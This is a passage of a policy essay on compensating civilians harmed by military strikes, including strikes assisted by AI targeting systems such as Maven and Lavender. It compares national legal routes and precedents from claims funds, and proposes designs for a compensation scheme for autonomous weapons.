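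Attiya Nabaheen was 15 when Israeli soldiers shot him near his home in Gaza in November 2014 and left him paralysed. A district court dismissed his suit in 2018 because of the declaration, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 2022. The law makes a conditional exception for people harmed in Israeli custody but none for mistaken air strikes. Families whose homes Israel has bombed since October 2023 therefore have no realistic claim, whether a person or a system such as Lavender proposed the target.

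The combat exemption would probably defeat those families' claims even without the declaration. In January 2009 an Israeli tank shelled the home of Izzeldin Abuelaish, a Gazan doctor who worked in Israeli hospitals, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The soldiers mistook people in the house for enemy spotters. His case arose before the declaration, but Israel's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 because the shelling was an act of combat.

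Israel has made ex gratia payments when another government or an international organisation pressed the claim. It paid the United Nations $10.5 million for damage to UN buildings and property in the 2008–09 Gaza war. In 2016 it agreed to pay $20 million for the relatives of Turkish activists whom its commandos had killed on a ship bound for Gaza. Families of civilians killed in Gaza have had no government with comparable influence over Israel to press their claims, and foreign state immunity generally prevents them from suing Israel in other countries' courts.

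### The routes compared

| Route | Legal basis | Burden of proof | Typical sum | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch court award (Chora) | Tort, for breaking the law of war | The state must show why it believed the target was military | €20,000 per widow in the Rawagede case | 15 years to judgment |
| Dutch voluntary payment (Mosul) | Ex gratia, after misidentification | The ministry investigates and decides | Reportedly about $1 million to the survivor of the 2015 strike | 5 years for the 2015 strike, 10 to an offer for the 2016 one |
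| Dutch community projects (Hawija) | Ex gratia | Individuals cannot apply | About €14.5 million spent or promised, none of it to individuals | 7 years until the first project was complete |
| British claims offices | Liability under English law | The claimant must show a wrong | £2,380 on average for an Afghan death | Usually while troops were still in the country |
| British court cases | Tort or human rights law | The claimant must prove the harm, and the state must justify a detention | £10,600 to £33,300 in the four *Alseran* awards | 5 to 14 years |
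| German payment (Kunduz) | Ex gratia | The ministry decides whom to pay | $5,000 per family | Less than a year |
| German court cases | State liability for officials' wrongs | The claimant must show a breach of duty | Nothing | 7 years to the last civil ruling |
| Israeli court cases (Gaza) | Tort, with bars for combat and enemy territory | The claimant must first get past both bars | Nothing for strikes | 8 years to the final dismissal of the Nabaheen case |

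## What happens when the mistake came from an AI system?

A family seeking a US condolence payment does not have to show what went wrong. Under Section 1213, payment depends on who caused the harm and who suffered it, so a commander can pay whether the mistake came from a pilot, an old database or software, or there was no mistake. In principle, the United States could compensate people for an AI system's error without working out who was to blame. Three strikes linked to US targeting software have become public in some detail, and no victim has reported a payment.

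The software in all three is Maven, a name used for both a project and a platform. Project Maven started as a set of algorithms that spot vehicles, people and buildings in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when staff protests led it to pull out, and Palantir stepped in. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see those detections next to satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, the platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have about 80,000.

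### Al-Qaim: an accepted death and no payment

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died on a night in February 2024 when the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. The Pentagon later accepted that one civilian had died that night, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi.

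The letter to his family, signed by the air force chief of staff, did not explain how he had died. The only money the family mentions came from the Iraqi Red Crescent, which gave them 250,000 dinars (£141) towards repairs to their house.

Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson answered that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements can be true if nobody recorded the software's role, because investigators would then find no sign of AI in the files. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says none of them examined the technology behind the choice of target.

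The military could keep such a record. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's detection algorithms, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Copying that label into the strike file would answer the question Airwars asked.

It would not show whether the software was wrong, though. Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from the parked car that the missile hit. If the car was a military target, the detection was correct and his death was incidental harm. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, where al-Qaim is. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish whether the software misidentified this car.

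None of this affects whether the family can receive money. The Pentagon has accepted that it killed a civilian, and it has published no finding that his relatives are ineligible. The family still needs a commander to decide to pay them.

### Barisha: the men in the van

Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the farm labourer who survived the strike on a van near Barisha in October 2019, has a different problem because the military maintains that he was an enemy.

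NPR, the US public radio network, sued for the Pentagon's file on the strike and received a redacted copy. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses it to reconstruct the last minute before the strike. At 11:26 p.m. US troops saw the van turn onto the road towards the compound they were raiding, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead of it. The van drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. When the men ran from the van, the aircraft fired at them again.

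The military's reasons for calling the men fighters have weakened. Officials first said that people in the van had fired on US helicopters, but an internal email from 2020 acknowledged that no shots came from it. A pilot reported a secondary explosion, which would suggest weapons on board, but the assessors later admitted they could not tell what the explosion was. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were "unlawful enemy belligerents", but Central Command said in 2023 that it could find no record of such an annex.

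Nobody from the Pentagon seems to have contacted Barakat. The Zomia Center, which has asked for his case to be reopened, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon lawyer, told NPR that the assessors had focused on whether the troops acted reasonably given what they knew. That is the right test of whether the strike was lawful, but a condolence payment depends on whether the dead were civilians, and a reasonable soldier can be wrong about that.

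Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi cites. The case is an odd example of an AI error because the algorithm seems to have correctly detected a vehicle. People then decided, within about a minute, that the men inside were hostile. Without Maven, the van might have passed unnoticed or surprised the soldiers at closer range.

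A perfect record of what the software did would not help Barakat get paid, because it would show a correct detection. He needs the military to change its classification of him. In 2023 he could no longer afford physical therapy at about $8 a session. The basic $5,000 payment would cover about 625 sessions.

### Minab: how many people died?

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 was by far the deadliest of the three. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Airwars spent months checking names and identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died and another 95 to 111 were injured, according to AP (2026).

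Other sources give different death tolls. *Families grieve in ruins of Iranian school* (Naharnet, 2026) describes a banner at the ruins that lists 120 pupils and 26 staff, with three more children missing and presumed dead. That count seems to leave out parents who died while collecting their children; Airwars found five such parents. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. CNN cites Iranian state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, but 168 is probably the total for children and adults together.

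The range is narrow given the conditions. The blast left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and families feared punishment for talking to foreign reporters. The Iranian government also used the number 168 as a symbol, including on football players' jackets. A list of names matters more for compensation than the total, and Airwars has one.

### How a school stayed on the target list

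The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images cited by Air Force Times show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website.

A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found. The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that these lists were known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating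 them.

The military had one more chance to catch the error. The platform it uses to develop targets carried alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was years old and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

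### Was AI to blame at Minab?

Nobody outside the investigation can say for certain whether AI contributed to the alleged US attack on a school in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into the platform, suggested roughly that many. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, saying that it works with Maven to find points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Times also reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data tools were at fault. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

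In September, US press reports on the Pentagon's unreleased findings also raised the possibility that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists reduced civilian-harm staffing among the causes.

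The evidence suggests the cause was much more likely an outdated database record than a faulty algorithm. No public source shows that software misread an image of the school. If the September reports are right, AI contributed by helping planners produce targets faster than they could check them, and by leading some planners to believe that a check was happening when it was not. O'Connor quotes former officials who say that, across the whole campaign, the systems largely worked as programmed and people could not keep up.

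Palantir's reply would also matter in court, because a family suing the company could not easily argue that the missing warning was a defect if the contract never required the platform to flag old data.

### An inquiry without an end

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's battle damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage is a full review of the intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered it by early July. A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and submitted the findings in April, but Central Command held on to them.

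A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But CNN's other sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. He later accepted that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. The administration had not accepted the blame by September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, whereas it admitted its mistake 19 days after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

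Here, uncertainty about the cause can delay a payment indirectly, because officials can say they will not acknowledge the harm until they have an explanation. Pentagon rules do not require them to wait, and by the first week of March the military had enough information to acknowledge the harm.

### Could the Minab families be paid?

Even an acknowledgement would probably not lead to a condolence payment, because the ban on paying people who live among a population at war with the United States seems to cover everyone in Iran. The wording may allow the Pentagon to argue that it is fighting the Iranian state and not the people of Minab, but the Pentagon has given no sign of adopting that reading.

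The requirement that recipients be "friendly" would also cause problems. The school belonged to a network set up for children of families close to the Revolutionary Guard. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the local Baluch minority, which the Iranian government often represses. A commander applying the test would have to distinguish between bereaved parents based on their employer, even though all the children killed were civilians.

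Paying the basic $5,000 for each person killed or injured would total between $1.26 million and $1.4 million, less than half of the annual ceiling, so cost is no obstacle. The relatives' suit in Tehran is unlikely to make the United States pay, so the settlement over Flight 655 is the more realistic precedent. It provided $150,000 for each victim without a wage, 30 times the basic condolence payment, but both governments had to be willing to settle.

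### What blocks payment, if not the machine?

Even if the military had kept a complete log of everything Maven did before all three strikes, the al-Rawi family would still depend on a commander's goodwill. The Pentagon's files would still list Barakat as an enemy, and the Minab families would still live in an enemy country.

A log would help victims more in court than in seeking an ex gratia payment, because a commander can decide on a payment without proof that a supplier's software led to the strike. In court, the log could provide that proof, and under the Dutch rule from *Chora*, a state that could not produce the log might lose for that reason.

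Missing records do block payments earlier in the process, when assessors try to match a family's report to a strike. Faster targeting makes this matching harder. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in Iran at 13,000 after one month, and each could lead to reports that someone has to check.

### Four kinds of error and the traces they leave

Some errors make it easier than others to tell whether software caused a death. The table sorts the errors by the evidence an investigator would need.

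| Error | Example | Trace it would leave | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | Software marks a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher | The video frame, the label, the confidence score and the version of the model | The military and the supplier, if they saved them |
| Stale data | A database still lists a school as part of a base | The date of the record, and later images that contradict it | Anyone with satellite images can show that the site had changed |
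| Wrong association | A system links a man to an armed group because of the people he phones | The data about him and the score or rule that connected them | The intelligence service |
| Hurried approval | An officer accepts a target within seconds | The times of the recommendation and the approval, and how many targets the officer handled that hour | The military |

A wrong detection is the easiest kind of AI mistake to test. Investigators can run the same frame through the same version of the model and see whether it gets the same result. They can do this only if somebody kept that version, and suppliers update their models often.

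Errors caused by outdated data leave the most public evidence. Reporters and human rights groups could show within days that the Minab school had been a school for years, but they could not see how old the planners' record was or the warnings attached to it.

A wrong association is the hardest error to detect from outside, and perhaps from inside as well. The missile hits the person the system named, at the address in the file, and the video shows a successful strike. An assessor who checks the strike against its target will find nothing wrong, because the mistake was choosing him as a target. His relatives can say that he was a baker, but they cannot know which phone call or group chat counted against him.

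When an officer approves a strike in a hurry, the only evidence of it may be the recorded times. At Barisha, NPR used recorded times to show how little warning the driver had. A single fast approval does not prove that the officer failed to think, since 20 seconds might be enough to confirm a tank in an empty field, but hundreds of approvals in a row at that pace are stronger evidence.

Several of these errors can occur in one strike. The Minab strike seems to have combined outdated data with hurried approval, and either one alone might have been harmless. With more time, someone might have checked the record and found that it was out of date.

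### Did civilian deaths rise after Maven arrived?

Individual cases cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. The only comparison across many strikes comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by its special forces. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts.

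Airwars compared the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and after that date. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's analysis, published with The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
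| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 or so came from strikes killing more civilians on average.

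Neither the rise in strikes nor the rise in deaths per strike can be attributed to Maven, because other changes could each have caused both. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The new designation loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. In addition, only about nine strikes in the earlier period reportedly harmed civilians, so a single raid that killed many civilians could shift the rate.

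Shabibi acknowledges these problems and concludes only that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that, but they don't show that AI increased harm either. Under the same looser rules but without Maven, the toll might have been lower or higher. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Only the military could run that test, and which strikes used Maven is classified.

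Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If that is true, the Pentagon has the data to show it.

Outsiders now have less information than they did in 2017. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped including casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in its strike announcements. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the start of December 2026, a record.

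### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza involves a different kind of error. One system, Gospel, proposes places to bomb, such as buildings. Another, Lavender, marked people because of their apparent links to Hamas, so its typical error would be wrongly linking someone to the group.

The Israeli magazine +972, which first described Lavender in April 2024, reported that officers expected it to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it should not have been there. The magazine's figures come from anonymous intelligence officers, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer said that as a human he had "zero added-value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

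The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law. It has been more open about Gospel, which it has presented on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly, with a person checking each recommendation.

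The two sides agree that software helped generate targets but disagree about how much checking followed. Spending twenty seconds on each person would hardly be an independent examination. The military could settle the dispute by publishing the times of recommendations and approvals, even with the names removed, but has not done so.

Human Rights Watch warned in 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That criticism applies even if analysts checked all the names carefully, because they would have checked them against much of the same data.

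The dispute has so far made no financial difference to families in Gaza, because Israeli law bars their claims either way. Israel has also never accepted that an AI-assisted strike killed a civilian.

### Has an autonomous weapon harmed a civilian?

In each of these cases a person approved the attack, at least formally. Clear public evidence of a civilian killed by an AI weapon that chose its own target is hard to find. Most existing weapons of this kind defend ships and bases, where civilians are rarely present. Pacholska treats weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation as hypothetical.

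Automated air defences have killed people by mistake. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook a British jet and an American one for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. The victims were military, so civilian compensation did not apply.

The case writers cite most often comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that government-aligned forces had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had been operating autonomously or that they had killed anyone. The manufacturer says a human operator decides on each attack.

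Ukraine is the most likely place for a first documented case, since both sides use drones that can keep homing in on a target after losing radio contact. Proof would be difficult because the same drone can fly under a pilot's control or finish the attack alone, and the fragments look identical either way. Only the drone's stored data would show which happened, and the explosion usually destroys it.

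Whether autonomous weapons have already harmed thousands of civilians, or none that anyone can prove, depends on whether the definition includes landmines. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off and nobody chooses who that will be. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes them. According to the Landmine Monitor, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 5,757 people in 2023, and 84 percent of those whose status was known were civilians.

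The definition also limits what a treaty could cover. In November 2026 governments at a UN conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the UN definition covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target. A treaty using that definition would not apply to Maven, which detected the van at Barisha, because a helicopter crew did the shooting.

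## What would a compensation scheme for autonomous weapons look like?

*War Torts* (Crootof 2016) illustrates what lawyers call the accountability gap with a hypothetical case in which a navy sends out an unmanned vessel to torpedo enemy warships, and it sinks a cruise ship, killing hundreds of passengers. A war crime requires a person who acted intentionally or recklessly. If engineers tested the vessel properly and the commander chose a sensible patrol area, there may be no such person.

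Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed that the state pay even when nobody is guilty. Others would ban the weapons or make states pay for lawful strikes as well. Only the last of these proposals would help families like those in al-Qaim and Minab, because people approved the strikes that killed their relatives.

### War torts

Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible. The same attack can also be a war crime if an individual is guilty. A weapon's acts would count as the acts of the state that fielded it, as a soldier's do. Most of this restates existing law, but Crootof adds a forum for claims and strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness.

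Crootof thinks strict liability suits autonomous weapons because they remain dangerous however carefully people use them, and because a family could rarely show which engineer or officer had been careless. Under a negligence rule, that family would bear the loss. The state's liability would also depend only on whether it took care each time it used the weapon. If the state had to pay for every accident, it would have a reason to consider how often to use the weapon at all, and to protect the weapon against hacking. Under strict liability, the state's only defense would be to prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

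Under the 2016 proposal, the family would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to show a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is one. If Milanovic is right that a reasonable mistake breaks no rule, a state that had tested its vessel thoroughly would owe the cruise passengers nothing. If an attack on civilians breaches the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed, the state would owe full reparation. The proposal would therefore work best if a treaty defined every misidentification by an autonomous weapon as a violation. Even then, it would not cover incidental harm from a proportionate attack.

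Crootof would send the claims to an independent tribunal. Governments often decline to press their citizens' claims, and few victims can afford to sue a state, so officials similar to prosecutors would choose which cases to bring. A single country could also pass a statute opening its own courts to these claims. Crootof thought in 2016 that the Alien Tort Statute might already allow some suits against individuals, but the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling has since made that very unlikely.

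States might agree to a compensation scheme to avoid something they would like even less. Crootof predicts that if an autonomous weapon caused a massacre, public anger would push courts to stretch criminal law until they could convict someone. Neither the Kabul nor the Minab strike has led to this, although people chose those targets. She also expects governments to pay more readily if payment carries no moral blame. Flight 655 gives this some support, since the United States offered money within days while rejecting Iran's description of the shootdown as a massacre. But the United States also refused to admit legal liability, which a war tort would require.

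Crootof later dropped both of the proposal's main limits. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, and *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to all armed conflicts and all weapons. Crootof wants a permanent institution because commissions that governments create for a single war help only the victims who already have political support. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) discusses how such an institution might work.

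### A ban instead of a fund?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) identifies the same gap and argues for a ban. A robot cannot intend anything, so it cannot commit a crime. Commanders are responsible for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, so they are not responsible under this rule if the robot has committed no crime. Civil suits face immunity defenses, and a family suing the manufacturer would struggle to prove a defect in software that may have worked as designed.

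The report also considers a no-fault scheme, in which victims would have to prove only that they were harmed. It rejects the scheme as a substitute for accountability because the scheme would not punish those responsible or deter others.

A fund paid for by the attacking state would give that state a small incentive to avoid accidents, since each one would cost it money. But Human Rights Watch is right that paying a family does not establish who did wrong, and the sums that militaries usually pay are too small to change their plans. A ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing for people harmed in AI-assisted strikes or by states that refused to sign. States could combine a ban with compensation. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions obliges its members to help people the weapons have injured, though the duty falls on the country where the victims live, not the one that dropped the bombs.

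### Should states pay for lawful strikes?

If a missile hits a house through an unlawful mistake, the law of war gives the owner's state a claim to reparation. Nobody can claim for the neighbour whose house collapses in the blast from a lawful strike, although both families need housing. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, one of the scholars Abraham cites, considers this unjust. Another, Yaël Ronen, is more concerned with incentives. Proportionality prohibits only excessive harm, so an attack expected to kill one bystander and an attack expected to kill three may both be lawful. Planners should choose the one that kills fewer, but their state pays nothing if they do not. A duty to compensate for lawful harm would make the deadlier attack more expensive for the state.

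Reisman (2013) points out in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* that human rights law and investment law let injured people bring claims in their own name, whereas the law of war does not. This difference can produce odd results. In 1987 Sri Lankan forces destroyed a shrimp farm during an operation against Tamil rebels, and more than 20 farm workers died. An investment tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay the farm's foreign shareholder $460,000 for its lost investment, but the award gave the workers' families nothing.

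Smart's *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* proposes paying all civilian victims regardless of negligence, and argues that the case for doing so is strongest when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict. That distinction is morally appealing but hard to use as a rule, because governments rarely agree about who started a war.

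States must already take constant care to spare civilians when they attack, and some lawyers now argue that this duty should continue afterward. They say a state should find out what harm it caused to civilians and repair it where feasible, even if the attack was lawful. They accept that failing to do so does not currently break the law, so their argument may persuade a government to write a better policy, but it would not help a family in court.

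The United States already compensates some war victims regardless of who was at fault. Since the 1940s, Congress has provided compensation for civilian contractors harmed by the hazards of war. If an Iraqi interpreter working for an American contractor dies on patrol, his widow can normally claim half of his wages, whoever killed him. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes a plan modeled on this system for any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. Because the plan would follow an existing American system, the American government could hardly call such claims impossible to administer, though an employer's records make the interpreter's identity and wage much easier to prove than a farmer's.

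Abraham rejects the idea that such payments are owed as damages. In *Frameworks for Accountability*, he argues that Crootof applies peacetime tort law to war too directly and blurs the line between harming people and wronging them. But he accepts in an earlier article that social insurance or an international fund can pay without any breach, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the money. Abraham has no objection if the fund describes a payment as insurance, but a family whose relative died in a reckless strike then gets no official finding that somebody wronged them.

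### Funds that have paid war victims

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for all direct losses and set up the UN Compensation Commission. The Commission used fixed sums and required only simple documents for most individuals. A bereaved family had to show little more than the fact and date of the death. Foreigners who had fled Kuwait or Iraq received a flat sum, and staff used computers to check hundreds of thousands of their claims against travel records. Families with larger losses could ask for more, but had to produce more evidence and wait longer.

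Because Iraq's invasion was unlawful, the commission held Iraq liable for damage from military operations by either side, without asking whether a particular attack had broken the law of war. It did not accept claims from Iraqis unless they also held another nationality. In February 1991, US aircraft bombed a shelter in Amiriyah, Baghdad, that planners took for a command bunker, and killed more than 400 civilians. Because of this rule, their families could not claim compensation.

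Ukraine and its allies are building on the same principle. The Register of Damage, which the Council of Europe set up in The Hague in 2023, collects claims and evidence but does not pay compensation. In December 2025 about 35 governments signed a convention for a claims commission that would decide how much each claimant should get. The convention takes effect only after 25 ratifications. Funding the awards is a separate problem. In 2022 Crootof wrote of roughly $300 billion in frozen Russian assets, but Luke Moffett, a law professor in Belfast, notes in Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024) that European governments were using interest on seized assets for weapons and debts.

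Neither model solves the problem of lawful strikes by autonomous weapons, because both depend on one side having started an unlawful war. Domestic funds come closer to solving it. Since 2009 an Iraqi law has compensated victims of military operations, military mistakes and terrorism without requiring claimants to prove who was responsible. According to Alexander's *Procedural Design and Terror Victim Compensation*, the United States created its fund for victims of the 11 September attacks within eleven days. Officials expected it to cost $3 billion to $4 billion, but it cost about $7 billion.

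| Scheme | Who pays | Payment for a death | Claims | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Compensation Commission | Iraq, from a share of its oil revenue | $2,500 per close relative, up to $10,000 per family, more with proof of loss | About 2.7 million filed and 1.5 million successful, worth $52.4 billion | 1991 to 2022 |
| Register of Damage for Ukraine | Nobody yet | Not decided | More than 80,000 by the end of 2025 | Open since April 2024 |
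| Iraq's domestic scheme | The Iraqi state | A grant and a pension | About 185,000 processed by 2016 | Since 2009 |
| 11 September fund | The US Treasury | From $250,000 to more than $7 million, about $2 million on average | About 5,560 paid | Under three years for the original fund |

### Choosing the rules

A scheme for autonomous weapons could require proof of fault, impose strict liability for violations, or pay without requiring proof of either. A fault rule would exclude nearly everyone, since families cannot see how officers tested or used the weapon. Strict liability would reach more of them, but there would still be disputes about what counts as a violation. Under a no-fault rule, the claimant would have to show only a death or injury, civilian status and a link to the state's operation. This is the best rule for a family that mainly wants money for a funeral or surgery, but the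 worst for one that wants an admission of wrongdoing.

The 11 September fund let families choose between a payment and a lawsuit. Crootof suggests a similar choice for war torts, between a quicker, more certain payment and a claim against the state before a tribunal. Families would have that choice only if the tribunal existed and the state had to appear before it.

The simplest source of money is the state that fired the weapon. A levy on suppliers has a precedent in the American vaccine injury scheme, which adds 75 cents to the price of a typical dose and has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. But the military would pay most of a levy on targeting software through higher prices, because it is the main customer. Private insurance is a poor candidate, since ordinary policies usually exclude war.

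Allies fighting together could pay into a joint fund in proportion to the strikes they carry out. Families would then not need to find out whose aircraft dropped the bomb, which took the families in Mosul seven years. Contributions would have to be compulsory. The International Criminal Court's trust fund for victims depends largely on voluntary contributions, and according to Articles of War, its income is €2 million to €5 million a year, although millions of victims live in places where the court has jurisdiction.

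An independent commission would judge claims more credibly than officers from the force that fired, but it would still depend on that force for evidence. Australia's scheme for victims of alleged unlawful killings by its special forces in Afghanistan lowers the standard of proof to "reasonably likely", but covers only incidents that an official inquiry had already identified. The International Court of Justice went further in 2022, in deciding what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of Congo for invading it. In the district that Uganda had occupied, Congo only had to prove that injuries had occurred, and Uganda had to show that it was not to blame.

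The judges in that case could not count individual victims, so they awarded overall sums, including $225 million for all the harm to people. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion in total. Abraham, who complains that such flexible rules are unclear, would allow overall sums only for losses that have no market price. A family also cannot tell from an overall sum how much of the money was meant for them.

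The scheme would need a separate rule for secret evidence. Britain already holds closed hearings in which a security-cleared lawyer sees secret evidence on a claimant's behalf but cannot discuss it with the claimant. A commission could combine such hearings with a presumption in the claimant's favour. Once a family had shown that its relative died at a place and time consistent with the state's operations, the commission would pay unless the state proved to a cleared reviewer that it had not fired or that the dead person was a fighter. Similarly, the American radiation compensation scheme does not require people who developed cancer after living near nuclear test sites to prove that fallout caused it. Stone (2025) describes the scheme's fixed payment as a limited apology.

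Fixed sums are faster to pay and give every family the same amount, but they undercompensate a widow with six children. Individually calculated sums reflect each family's losses, but they give more to the families of high earners. Kenneth Feinberg, who calculated the awards for the 11 September fund, later concluded that every family should have received the same amount. A basic fixed payment with supplements for dependants and medical care would avoid most of these problems.

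### What would 500 deaths a year cost?

Suppose a state's autonomous weapons kill 500 civilians a year, each death leaves one eligible family, every family receives a payment, and €1 is worth $1.15. This example leaves out injuries, property damage and the scheme's running costs.

| Rate | Per death | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic US condolence payment | $5,000 | $2.5 million |
| Kuwait fixed sum, at the family maximum | $10,000 | $5 million |
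| Dutch settlement after the Rawagede judgment (€20,000) | $23,000 | $11.5 million |
| Kuwait family maximum, adjusted for inflation since 1991 | About $24,000 | About $12 million |
| Flight 655 settlement, victim without a wage | $150,000 | $75 million |
| Average 11 September award for a death | About $2 million | About $1 billion |

At the lowest rate, the bill would fit within the $3 million that Congress already authorises each year. At the Flight 655 rate, it would still be less than the price of one F-35 fighter. Compensating the injured as well would double every total if two people were hurt for every person killed and each received half as much as a bereaved family.

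A fund for all weapons and all wars would be much larger. The UN recorded about 48,000 civilian deaths in armed conflicts in 2024, and paying the Rawagede rate for each would cost $1.1 billion. That is a lot for a fund that relies on donations, but it is less than 0.1% of world military spending, which exceeds $2 trillion a year.

### Objections

Moffett reports that critics call war insurance "blood money" and fear that it would let armies buy permission to violate the law. Payments of a few thousand dollars a death would hardly have that effect, because militaries already harm civilians without paying. The greater danger is that officials would treat a payment as the end of the matter. The scheme should therefore leave criminal and civil claims intact when someone accepts money, unlike the 11 September fund, which made recipients give up their right to sue the airlines. Staff who find evidence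 of a violation should have to pass it to investigators.

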